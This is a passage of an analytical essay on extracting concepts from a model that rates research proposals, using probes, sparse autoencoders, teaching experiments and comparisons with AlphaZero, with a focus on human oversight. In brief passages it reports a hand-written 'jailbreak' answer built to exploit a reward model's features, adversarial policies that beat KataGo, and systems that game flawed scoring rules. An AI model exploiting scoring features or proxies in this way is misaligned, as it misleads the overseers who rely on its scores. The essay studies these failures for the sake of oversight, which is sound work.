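Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Chatbot developers use the same formula to train reward models, which use people's choices between two answers to learn how to score new ones. Scientific Judge instead writes out its reasoning and then names a paper, so it has no score. A researcher could use the log odds of its two possible answers as a score difference, but this number might change each time the model writes new reasoning. Starting with a model that outputs a score directly would be easier.

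### Probing for familiar criteria

The first probes would test for criteria that a review panel might discuss, such as novelty, feasibility, sample size and the prestige of the researchers. Each criterion needs labels, which could come from reviewers' ratings for novelty and feasibility, the proposal's text for sample size, and the researchers' publication records for prestige.

Tong and colleagues give Scientific Judge only titles, abstracts and dates. If a probe could still predict prestige from the model's activations, those activations must contain clues from the topic or the writing. As with AlphaZero, running the same probes on the model from before its citation training would show whether that training made prestige easier to predict.

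The researcher could then predict the model's scores from the criteria, as McGrath's group did with AlphaZero's value head. Suppose one extra point of novelty adds 0.5 to the score, a tenfold larger sample adds 0.4, and one extra point of prestige adds 0.2. Proposal A is one point more novel than B, but its sample is a hundred times smaller and its prestige one point lower. The two are equally feasible. The predicted score difference is

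$$0.5 - 2(0.4) - 0.2 = -0.5$$

By these criteria B should win, yet the model prefers A by 0.8. The familiar criteria therefore miss the real difference by 1.3.

Some of that gap could come from the formula. It assumes that going from 40 volunteers to 400 is worth as much as going from 400 to 4,000, but the model may score the two increases differently. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), a paper on evaluators such as peer reviewers, proves that wrongly assuming linear preferences can distort which criteria seem important. The researcher should try more flexible formulas before concluding that the model uses something unfamiliar.

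### Contrasting preferred and rejected proposals

Schut's group took their contrasts from AlphaZero's search, which a research-value model doesn't have. The nearest substitute is a set of pairs in which the model prefers one proposal to the other. Writing $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the activations, the researcher would look for a sparse vector $v$ that satisfies

$$v\cdot(h_A - h_B) \ge 1$$

for every pair in which the model prefers A.

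Copying the method this directly would probably achieve little. Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, $r = u \cdot h$. The preferred proposal in every pair then already scores higher along $u$, and scaling $u$ up enough satisfies all the inequalities. So a contrast over thousands of varied pairs could rediscover the direction for "what this model scores highly", which is what the overseer wanted explained.

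A better choice would be pairs like A and B, where the familiar criteria predict the wrong winner. But the winners may have little in common. One proposal might win because it would decide between theories, and another because it would produce a useful instrument. The researcher needs a way to separate these reasons, and sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for this.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

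A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how strongly each direction on a long list is present in a layer's activations, and a decoder, which adds the directions back together. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use, the two parts are

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

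Here $x$ is the list of activations, $z$ the strengths of the features and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. $\text{TopK}$ keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ to make $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ small.

The autoencoder has more features than the layer has activations, so it can give a frequent combination of activations its own feature. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). With $k=1$ and $b=0$, the decoder can rebuild the activations (2.1, 2.1) only by using the third direction with a strength of 3. In the larger of Zhang and colleagues' models, the autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text.

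This training doesn't guarantee that a feature means something to people. The hope is that each text contains only a few ideas out of a very large number, so the reconstruction with the lowest loss uses features that match those ideas.

The autoencoder might give the following breakdown of the sleep proposals if the score is a weighted sum of features and each familiar criterion happens to correspond to one feature.

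| Feature | Strength in A minus strength in B | Weight | Effect on score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sample size | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Prestige | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Feature 31, no label yet | +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| All others together | | | +0.1 |
| Total | | | +0.8 |

Feature 31 accounts for nearly all of the gap that the familiar criteria left. To find out what it represents, the researcher would read the proposals in which it is strongest, or ask a language model to describe what they share.

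### What researchers have found in reward models

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, attached a sparse autoencoder and trained one weight $w_i$ for each feature's activation $z_i$, so that the score is $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$. GPT-4o then described the features from texts that activated them. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. The descriptions can be loose; for example, the one for calculations also covers stories with a technical theme.

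They report that this model outperforms conventional reward models, which suggests that a reward model can be readable without losing accuracy. *SparseRM* (2025) takes a similar approach, training a small scoring layer on directions from a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides a reward model into 20 experts that specialise in different inputs. One handles requests for advice on a personal, professional or academic challenge. That description covers only which requests the expert handles, and an overseer would also want to know what makes one answer better than another.

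These are new models built to be readable, but a funder who already uses a research-value model needs a method that works on an existing one. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained reward model and compares its features on chosen and rejected answers to find the ones related to safety. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, applies the same technique to a 7-billion-parameter model and looks for the features that raise or lower the reward most. The researchers used such features to hand-write a "jailbreak" answer designed to exploit the model's scoring. Raising a score on purpose is better evidence of understanding a feature than giving it a plausible label.

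### Features of human preferences

The closest working example of the contrast step is *What's in My Human Feedback?*, a study of preference data by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026). They took seven collections of paired chatbot answers and used a separate network to turn each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The autoencoder had only 32 features, of which about four were active for each pair.

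A language model described each feature from five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong. To check each description, a second language model read up to 300 new pairs and marked which answer in each pair fitted the description better. The researchers kept the description only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature. They then measured how each feature related to people's choices after accounting for the answers' lengths.

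The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766, so the readable features recovered roughly two thirds of its improvement over guessing. Of 5,000 written explanations people gave for their choices, 60.4% fitted at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

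This is encouraging, but the features describe the data, not a reward model's internals. To explain a research-value model, the researcher would have to predict the model's choices instead of people's, preferably using the model's own activations. Text embeddings may also miss what matters most in research, such as whether an experiment would work. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions for a similar reason, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct.

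The choice of pairs also limits which preferences we can find. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can't reveal a preference if its paired answers never differ in the relevant way. Tong and colleagues matched papers by field and date, so their pairs would reveal little about a preference for one field over another.

A single analysis of all fields could hide some preferences too. For example, the model might reward large samples in medicine but penalise them in psychology, where they may indicate a routine survey, and the two effects would cancel out. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts feature selection to conditions that a researcher specifies, such as a text's policy area or time period. The same approach could separate the fields here.

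*FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained with different random starting values often learn different features, so Feature 31 would be more convincing if several autoencoders produced something like it. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge a series of negative results for autoencoders, but argue that these mostly concern known concepts, for which other methods work at least as well. They argue that autoencoders are especially useful for listing unknown concepts. If they are right, ordinary probes are the better tool for known concepts such as novelty and sample size, and the autoencoder should be used only for what the probes don't explain.

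### Changing the feature and the text

The next step is to check that feature 31 affects the score and that its description is accurate. These need separate tests.

Suppose the feature has a strength of 2 in proposal A and 0 in B. Setting it to 0 in A lowers A's score by 1.2 to 0.2, which puts B ahead. When the score is a weighted sum of features, this result follows directly from the arithmetic in the table. It shows that the feature affects the score, but not what the feature represents. If the change were made in an earlier layer, its effect would depend on the later layers, and the researcher could compare it with the effects of random changes of the same size.

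When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety-related features, the scores shifted substantially on safety-related texts but hardly at all on others. The features are therefore probably related to safety, though a group of features can be related to a topic without any of them matching its label exactly.

Editing the text tests the description more directly. Someone could rewrite proposal A so that both theories predict the same result, without changing its sample, methods or length. If A's score falls by 0.9, while an equally large but irrelevant edit changes it by 0.1, the label "decides between rival theories" has some support. A stricter test would keep phrases such as "the theories make opposite predictions" but change the design so that it could no longer separate the theories. If the score stays high, the feature responds to the phrasing. This is the same idea as Press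 and Golubev's nearby negatives in chess.

Movva and colleagues' results show why such tests matter, because an accurate description of a feature can still suggest the wrong explanation for a preference. In one dataset, an answer's predicted chance of winning was 34 percentage points lower when it emphasised sustainability. The people choosing probably weren't objecting to environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the researchers concluded from reading the examples that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions.

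Changing the training data can show where a preference comes from. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, users strongly disliked refusals, even of harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss in the model's other abilities. The equivalent for a research-value model would be to reverse the citation labels in the pairs where feature 31 is strongest and see whether a retrained model loses its preference for studies like A. That requires the original training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

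### Teaching a weaker model

Schut's group kept a concept only if its prototypes helped a student, a weaker version of AlphaZero. The prototypes here would be pairs in which feature 31 decides the outcome. The student could be a smaller model of the same kind, such as Tong and colleagues' smaller version of Scientific Judge, which scores 77.3% on their main test, about five points below the larger one.

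The rule for choosing a student would have to change. Schut and colleagues looked for a student that agreed with the teacher on less than 20% of the prototypes. In chess, with dozens of legal moves, low agreement is a sign that the student hasn't learned the concept. With only two proposals to choose from, such a student would agree about half the time by chance, and one that agrees less than 20% of the time strongly favors the proposal the teacher rejects. A suitable student would therefore start near 50%.

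Suppose the student agrees with the teacher on 50% of unseen prototype pairs before training and 72% afterwards. Another copy of the student trains on equally difficult pairs that don't involve feature 31, and reaches 58%. The 14-point difference between the two copies would be evidence that the prototypes share something learnable.

I expect this filter to remove less than it did in chess, because many uninteresting preferences are easy to teach. A student could learn a model's preference for long abstracts from a few examples. The filter can remove directions with no consistent meaning, but the researcher still has to rule out shortcuts such as length, as Movva and colleagues did.

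### Showing the pairs to overseers

Overseers would then study prototype pairs of proposals, see which proposal the model preferred in each, and try to work out why. A comparison group, which Schut's study with grandmasters lacked, should spend the same time on ordinary pairs.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closest to this with people. Its method prompts a language model for reasons to choose each of two options, groups the reasons into named dimensions such as "privacy", and fits a direction in a text encoder's embedding space for each dimension. When someone chooses between two moral dilemmas or films, the system describes in words what it has inferred about their preferences and lets them correct it.

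In two studies with 450 and 449 participants, restricting the preference model to these named dimensions predicted people's later choices better than restricting it to random directions. Corrections could improve the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles. So people can work with named dimensions and give useful corrections.

But the participants were correcting statements about themselves. If the system inferred that someone disliked sad films, that person could say it was wrong. An overseer has no such direct knowledge of why a research-value model preferred proposal A, so she could be convinced by an explanation that is wrong.

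The method also starts from reasons that a language model can already state, so it would be unlikely to find an idea without a name. Ten dimensions captured only about 14 to 17% of the variation between the options in the dilemmas and films, although much of the remaining variation may not affect anyone's choices.

### Predicting the model's next choice

The final test is whether overseers can predict the model's choices on pairs they haven't seen. If the proposal with more of feature 31 were usually also more novel, an overseer could do well by picking the more novel one. At least half the test should therefore consist of pairs like A and B, in which the familiar criteria lead to the wrong prediction. Some pairs should also resemble the prototypes but lack the feature, to catch overseers who have learned a superficial pattern.

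Suppose the comparison group would be right 50% of the time and the taught group 65%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of answers needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5 + 0.65\times0.35)}{0.15^2} \approx 166$$

This treats the answers as independent, but answers from the same person are likely to be related, so the number needed would be higher. The grandmasters gave about 50 answers in each phase. Research proposals take longer to read than chess positions, but there are far more scientists than grandmasters, and a study of this size looks feasible.

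Success would show that the overseers had learned something about the model, but not that the model's preference for such proposals is correct. Overseers can predict the model's preferences just as easily when those preferences are biased.

### A candidate biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

Interpretability company Goodfire and biotechnology company Prima Mente made the best-known attempt to get new science out of a model in this way. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes their work on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of DNA and the chemical tags attached to it, known as methylation. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers expected the classifier to depend mostly on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease.

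Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the classifier's last layer. A sparse autoencoder was then trained on that layer, and gradient attribution estimated each feature's contribution to the output by measuring how sensitive the output was to small changes in that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

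To test the idea outside the network, the researchers built a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful when they repeatedly resampled their data. They trained the classifier on 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
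|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Testing on a separate group was right, and fragment length did better than guessing. The claim that it generalises better than the older kinds of marker is much less certain. The intervals overlap widely, and Goodfire doesn't report an interval for the difference. With 25 people, a few unusual patients could change how the markers rank.

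Goodfire acknowledges these limits, describing the work as an early proof of concept and noting that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire goes further and calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim seems premature until a study with more patients confirms the result. The idea was also only partly new, since researchers already study fragment lengths to detect cancer.

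The simple classifier suggests a useful extra test for a research-value model. Once researchers had a description of feature 31, they could ask people to score published proposals for it without using the model. If the scores helped predict which projects later succeeded, the description would be valuable even if the network used something slightly different. But scoring proposals would be harder than measuring fragment length, because people may disagree about whether a study really decides between two theories.

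### Concepts without words

An unavoidable flaw of the sleep example is that feature 31 represents a familiar idea, because nobody can make up an example of an idea that people don't have. The procedure would be most valuable when the proposals that strongly activate a feature seem to share something but every description of it fails.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), gives a way to calculate how much predictive power can be lost when a feature is described imperfectly. Their method looks for features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and turns them into hypotheses in words. On three real tasks, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the alternatives.

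Let $Z$ be whether a feature is active in a text and $\hat{Z}$ whether the description applies. $S$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies. Suppose the model prefers proposals 30 percentage points more often when feature 31 is active, and that both the feature and its description occur in 10% of proposals. If recall and precision are both 95%, $\delta$ is about 0.06, so the description keeps at least 24 of the 30 points. If both are 80%, $\delta$ is about 0.22 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 8 points. The actual loss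 could be smaller, but a description that sounds nearly right may explain much less of the model's behaviour than the feature does.

Schut's group relied on grandmasters to see the pattern in examples instead of describing it in words, but they acknowledge that other fields may need new language. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued for inventing words for machine concepts that existing vocabulary doesn't capture. In a follow-up on neologism learning, researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and use examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent the word. They can then ask the model what the word means and check the answer by using the explanation in place of the word.

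A funder might call proposals with a high value for feature 31 "forked". The word would help a panel discuss the concept before anyone could define it, much as Go players can talk about good shape. It would help only if members who had seen the same examples agreed on which new proposals were forked. Otherwise, they would be using the word for different things without realizing it.

In 2025, Kim and other colleagues also proposed that language models should teach their users through conversation, adapting to what each person already knows. An overseer could ask whether a larger sample would change the score, or request an example from her own field. This could be far more efficient than studying fixed pairs. But the model may not describe its own computations correctly when it explains them, so the test on unseen pairs would become more important.

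### Microscope AI

Some alignment researchers want to extract knowledge from models for a broader reason. If people could learn what a model knows, they could act on it themselves without letting the model make decisions. This idea is called microscope AI and is usually credited to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The funder would study the research-value model, learn to recognise studies that decide between theories, and then judge proposals without the model. If the model had learned something false or harmful, people would have a chance to notice before acting on it.

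To work on superhuman systems, the extraction can't depend on people already knowing the answers. Collin Burns has argued that unsupervised methods should scale to such systems because they don't need those answers. In 2022, he and his colleagues found, without using labels, directions in language models that correlate with whether a statement is true. Their method pairs each statement with its negation and searches for a direction along which their probabilities add up to about 1 and aren't both close to 0.5.

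But truth isn't the only property that behaves this way. Whether most experts would agree with a statement also tends to change when someone negates it. For a model trained on citations, truth and expert agreement could be very hard to separate. A direction that seems to represent "this project will succeed" might instead represent "other researchers will admire this project", and checking for logical consistency would not reveal the difference.

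Microscope AI is also slower than following the model's ranking, because a funder first has to run experiments and train a panel. She also loses whatever part of the model's judgement the panel can't absorb. In Movva and colleagues' preference data, readable features left about a third of the reward model's advantage unexplained. If competing funders follow the ranking and get better results, the slower method will be hard to justify.

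I think the most serious objection is that the model may rank proposals well because it has absorbed thousands of small facts rather than concepts. These could include which techniques fail, which datasets have errors and which questions other groups have already answered. Each fact would affect only a few proposals. A researcher could extract them one at a time, and each might be true and teachable, but no overseer could learn enough of them to replace the model.

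## What chess supplies that research does not

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to check in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. They also relied on exact rules, a search that keeps the moves AlphaZero rejected, an endless supply of new games, complete descriptions of positions, and human concepts already written as code. A research-value model has few of these, and each one it lacks weakens a different part of the extraction procedure.

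### A fixed goal and exact rules

A chess game ends in an undisputed win, draw or loss. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of anecdotes that learning algorithms with a well-specified goal can find strategies that experts missed for centuries. When the goal is a rough proxy for what people want, the same algorithms often find ways to score well without doing anything useful.

Citations are a rough proxy for research quality. A feature that raises a proposal's predicted citations might represent "settles an open question" or "gives later authors something convenient to cite", and the extraction procedure would work equally well on both. A researcher could remove some bad features by keeping only those that also predict measures with different flaws, such as whether other labs can replicate the result, but replications are rare and slow.

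Exact rules also let a player check an explanation. Anyone who doubts that AlphaZero's bishop move provokes a weakness can play out the lines and look at the black king. If a panel is told that proposal A would decide between two theories of sleep, it can check the logic of the design, but only running the experiment will show whether 40 volunteers are enough to tell the theories apart.

The rules of chess stay the same, so a plan that worked in 2017 still works. In research, the value of a study depends on what other people have already done. Once one study has decided between two theories, a second study that does the same is worth much less, even if their proposals are identical.

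### Continuations that nobody followed

Schut's group used AlphaZero's search to get a chosen line and an inferior one from the same position, with an estimated value for each. In research, the obvious substitute is a funder's archive of rejected proposals, which has the texts but usually no outcomes, because nobody did the work. If the applicants found money elsewhere, the outcome may be for a smaller or revised project.

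Both projects in a funded pair have outcomes, but the panel's choices can make those outcomes misleading. Suppose a funder receives 400 proposals and rejects only those that are both familiar and weak in their methods. Suppose also that success depends entirely on the methods.

| Type of proposal | Received | Funded | Would succeed if funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, sound methods | 100 | 100 | 50% |
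| Novel, weak methods | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| Familiar, sound methods | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Familiar, weak methods | 100 | 0 | 20% |

Here, 35% of proposals would succeed, whether novel or familiar. But among the funded projects, 35% of the novel ones and 50% of the familiar ones succeeded, because the panel funded familiar proposals only when their methods were sound. A model trained on these outcomes could learn to penalise novelty, and a researcher could then extract that mistaken preference and teach it to people.

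The model could avoid the mistake if the texts showed how sound the methods were, but panels also consider information the texts leave out, such as an interview with the applicants.

Funding some projects by lottery would help. Suppose the funder also picks 10 of the 100 rejected proposals at random, and 2 of them succeed. Each had a one in ten chance of funding, so each success counts as ten. In general,

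$$\text{estimated successes} = \sum_{i\ \text{funded}} \frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if project $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is its chance of funding. For the familiar proposals this gives 50 + 20 = 70 successes out of 200, which is the correct 35%. The method can't help with a kind of project that no funder ever supports, because its chance of funding is zero and there are no outcomes to weight.

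Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang ran an experiment in 2025 that avoids much of this problem. They randomly assigned ideas, some by experts and some by a language model, to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers had preferred the language model's ideas as proposals, but after the projects were finished, the scores for those ideas fell more than the scores for the experts' ideas, and the lead disappeared. Reviewers' opinions of a proposal therefore did not reliably predict even their opinions of the finished project.

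When experiments are quick, researchers can also run the option they rejected. Matching the scale of AlphaZero's search would still take a long time. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move in training, and 800 one-hour experiments would take one machine 33 days. Doing this for all 3,974 positions from which Schut's group extracted concepts would take more than three million machine-hours. Ten experiments per position would reduce that to about 40,000, which a large laboratory could manage. But an hour is too short to answer some questions, such as whether sleep improves memory.

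### Citations as the final score

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future:

$$I(p) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

Here $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations that paper $p$ receives in year $t$. This defines impact as citations, so the accuracy of Scientific Judge can't show whether citations track anything more valuable. The real labels also stop long before the limit. For papers from 2025, the counts date from 22 July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after a slow start.

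Scientific Judge also predicts reviewers' scores and online attention well, which suggests that both have something in common with citations. But all three measure how people received a paper, not whether its claims held up.

Predictions can also become less accurate as a field changes. The table shows how versions of Scientific Judge that started from different language models perform on pairs of papers from the training period (up to 2024) and on pairs from 2025.

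| Starting model | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 76.6% | 68.8% | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.9% | 72.5% | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.5% | 73.9% | −7.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.3% | 80.9% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 |

The two sets of pairs aren't strictly comparable. In mathematics and some smaller fields, the 2025 pairs could differ by as few as 12 citations, compared with 32 in the main test. But in computer science and physics the minimum was 32 in both tests, and the largest Qwen2.5 version lost 12.0 points in computer science and only 1.7 in physics.

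A likely explanation is that computer science changes faster and that Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, had no information about the topics that became popular in 2025. The Qwen3 models came out later and may have been trained on some of the 2025 papers, but the 30-billion-parameter version did almost as well on papers published after its release. Its training data may have been more up to date on each field without including those particular papers.

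If this is right, concepts extracted from a research-value model could go out of date within a year or two in a fast-moving field. A researcher would have to retest them on newer papers, whereas Schut's group could assume that good chess ideas would remain useful.

### Inputs, labels and fresh tests

AlphaZero's input contains everything the rules require, but a research proposal's title and abstract contain little information about the team's skill or equipment. Two proposals with nearly identical text can therefore have opposite outcomes for reasons missing from the model's input. When researchers compare successful proposals with failed ones, some differences will be accidental, and others, such as a confident writing style, may look like concepts when they are only clues to the missing information. Longer inputs would help, but they also contain more of these clues.

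Labels for familiar concepts are another problem. McGrath's group could calculate theirs with code, but novelty and feasibility need human judgement. If the labels for a yes/no criterion are right 80% of the time, a probe that detects the criterion perfectly will agree with only 80% of them. On the scale McGrath's group used, where guessing scores 0, it would score 0.6. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model represents novelty poorly. Having several people rate the same proposals would at least show how much they disagree.

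Chess also provides as many new test positions as anyone wants. Schut's group used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games just to measure novelty. Tong and colleagues had only 194 pairs of papers published after the release of the Qwen3 models, and new pairs can appear no faster than researchers publish papers.

Small tests are risky when there are many candidate features. If a researcher tests 1,000 useless features on 50 pairs each and keeps those that predict the winner at least 64% of the time, about 32 will pass by luck. With 500 pairs each and the same threshold, almost certainly none would.

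Self-play also lets developers work on a particular mistake. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo's developer David Wu describes training it for a week on 28 graphics processors, using self-play that explored only one difficult problem that strong Go programs had all failed on. Someone who finds that a research-value model misjudges small psychology studies can't generate a week's worth of new study results to train it on.

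### A concept that was wrong

An evaluator can play brilliantly and still get a lot wrong, as the best-known failure of superhuman Go programs shows. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. One of them won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although these opponents lose even to amateurs.

The attack on KataGo exploited its mistake about cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a ring. To play well, a program must judge whether a group is safe from capture. KataGo does this very well for ordinary groups but badly for cyclic ones. According to a forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until a move or two before it loses the cyclic group.

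Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found the mistake hard to remove. KataGo's developer had been adding cyclic positions to its training since December 2022, but a new opponent still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. Another version of KataGo, trained for nine rounds against ever newer opponents, lost 42% of its games to the last of them. A Go program that the researchers trained with a different type of network, a vision transformer, lost 78%. All these figures are for programs using a very large search.

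Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would reveal its mistake. Several other strong Go programs have the same weakness, so agreement between evaluators trained in similar ways is poor evidence that they are right. The same would be true of several research-value models trained on citations.

Suppose a researcher had extracted KataGo's concept of a safe group before anyone knew that KataGo misjudges cyclic groups. Cyclic groups are rare in ordinary games, so the prototypes would have contained few. A student would have learned to recognise safe groups, a professional would probably have found the examples convincing, and both would have done well on new prototypes. The concept could have passed every test that Schut's group used and still been wrong about cyclic groups.

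The error showed up in actual games, where the result was beyond dispute because the stones were captured. Some games also have exact answers to check a program against. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, for which a computer can calculate perfect play. The program became strong at both games but did not routinely find the perfect moves.

In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), researchers used an exact solver on a problem in which Black saves a group by first giving up several stones. The network's values for some positions were badly wrong, including one of 0.99 in White's favour, out of a maximum of 1. The researchers suggest that such patterns are too rare in the training data.

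A research-value model could have a similar blind spot for an unusual kind of study. If it overrates that kind, years of disappointing results might reveal the error, though each project could have failed for other reasons. If it underrates that kind and funders follow its ratings, nobody will do the studies that could prove it wrong.

A partial substitute is to check whether the model is consistent, which requires no outcomes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests language models' evaluations of chess positions by mirroring the board or swapping the colours in ways that should leave the value unchanged or change it predictably. Someone could similarly reword a research proposal without changing its content and see whether the model's score changes. A large change would reveal an error, but a consistent model can still be wrong. For example, KataGo would probably misjudge a cyclic group just as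 badly on a rotated board.

### Fields closest to games

Some research, such as formal mathematics, has much more in common with chess than sleep studies do. In formal mathematics, people write proofs in a language that a computer can check. What remains to be proved is like a chess position, and each proof step is like a move. After each step, the checker works out exactly what remains, so a program can search through possible proofs, keep the failed branches and practise on as many problems as it can generate. Schut and colleagues' method might work there with few changes.

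However, the concepts it found would mostly be about how to prove a theorem. The checker doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving, which is what a research-value model is meant to estimate. Researchers could estimate part of a theorem's value by counting how many later proofs use it or how much shorter it makes them. This would be faster than waiting for citations, but it would miss theorems that matter because they change how people think about a subject.

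In machine-learning engineering, researchers can start two experiments from the same code and compare the scores within hours. Both branches then have measured results, which is an advantage over chess, where AlphaZero's search only estimates the value of most lines. The scores are noisy, though, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A benchmark score is also a proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe systems that exploit a flawed scoring rule and others that exploit a bug in the environment, and either kind of exploit could produce a concept that raises the score without improving anything people care about.

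| | Chess | Formal mathematics | Machine-learning engineering | Sleep studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What follows from a choice | Computed exactly | Computed exactly | Measured by running it | Measured by a long study |
| Trying a rejected option | Almost free | Usually cheap | Minutes to weeks | Months or years |
| What the result may miss | Nothing about who won | Whether the theorem matters | Whether the gain holds elsewhere | Whether the finding is important |

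Machine-learning engineering therefore looks like the best place to try the whole procedure first. Researchers could extract concepts from a model that predicts which of two changes will work better, teach them to engineers, and give a comparison group ordinary examples. Both groups would then choose between new changes, and the researchers would run every option, chosen or not. The results would show whether the engineers made better choices, even in cases where the model was wrong, whereas the grandmaster study could measure only whether players agreed with AlphaZero more often.

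## Why a teachable concept may not be enough for oversight

The engineers in the proposed experiment would succeed if they made better choices. An overseer must also judge whether a research-value model's preferences are acceptable and how far to let them influence which studies get funded. Teaching can improve choices without helping with this judgement. For example, a wine critic who secretly takes money from one vineyard may still give an apprentice only sound lessons in recognising good wine.

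To judge a model's preferences, an overseer needs concepts that cause the model's choices and account for most of them. She must also be able to apply the concepts to new proposals, and they must reveal any preferences she would object to. Schut and colleagues designed their procedure for a different purpose, to find and teach new chess knowledge, and it meets these conditions only in part.

### Explanations that predict without causing

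A network can represent a concept without using it, and an explanation in words can likewise name a feature that doesn't affect the network's output. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with reward models in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to read two chatbot answers, knowing which one the reward model had scored higher, and to name features that might explain the preference. Another language model then tested each explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is correct, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

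The table shows results on new pairs for one of the three reward models they studied.

| | GPT-4o without extra training | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts the preference | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Adding the feature raises the score | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Removing the feature lowers the score | 43.5% | 58.6% |
| Both changes work | 35.6% | 48.4% |

The trained explainer's explanations predicted the preference about nine times in ten, but fewer than half passed both rewriting tests. An explanation such as "this answer is more polite" could predict the right winner because polite answers also tend to be more detailed, even if the reward model responds only to the detail. The explainer also had access to the winner when it wrote each explanation, which made prediction an easy test. However, a failed rewriting test doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the rewriting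 may have damaged the answer in some other way.

Amplifying the chess concept vectors changed AlphaZero's play, but an overseer needs to know whether a concept decided the particular cases she is reviewing. To check this in the sleep example, someone should both remove the conflict between theories from proposal A and add one to proposal B.

### The unexplained remainder

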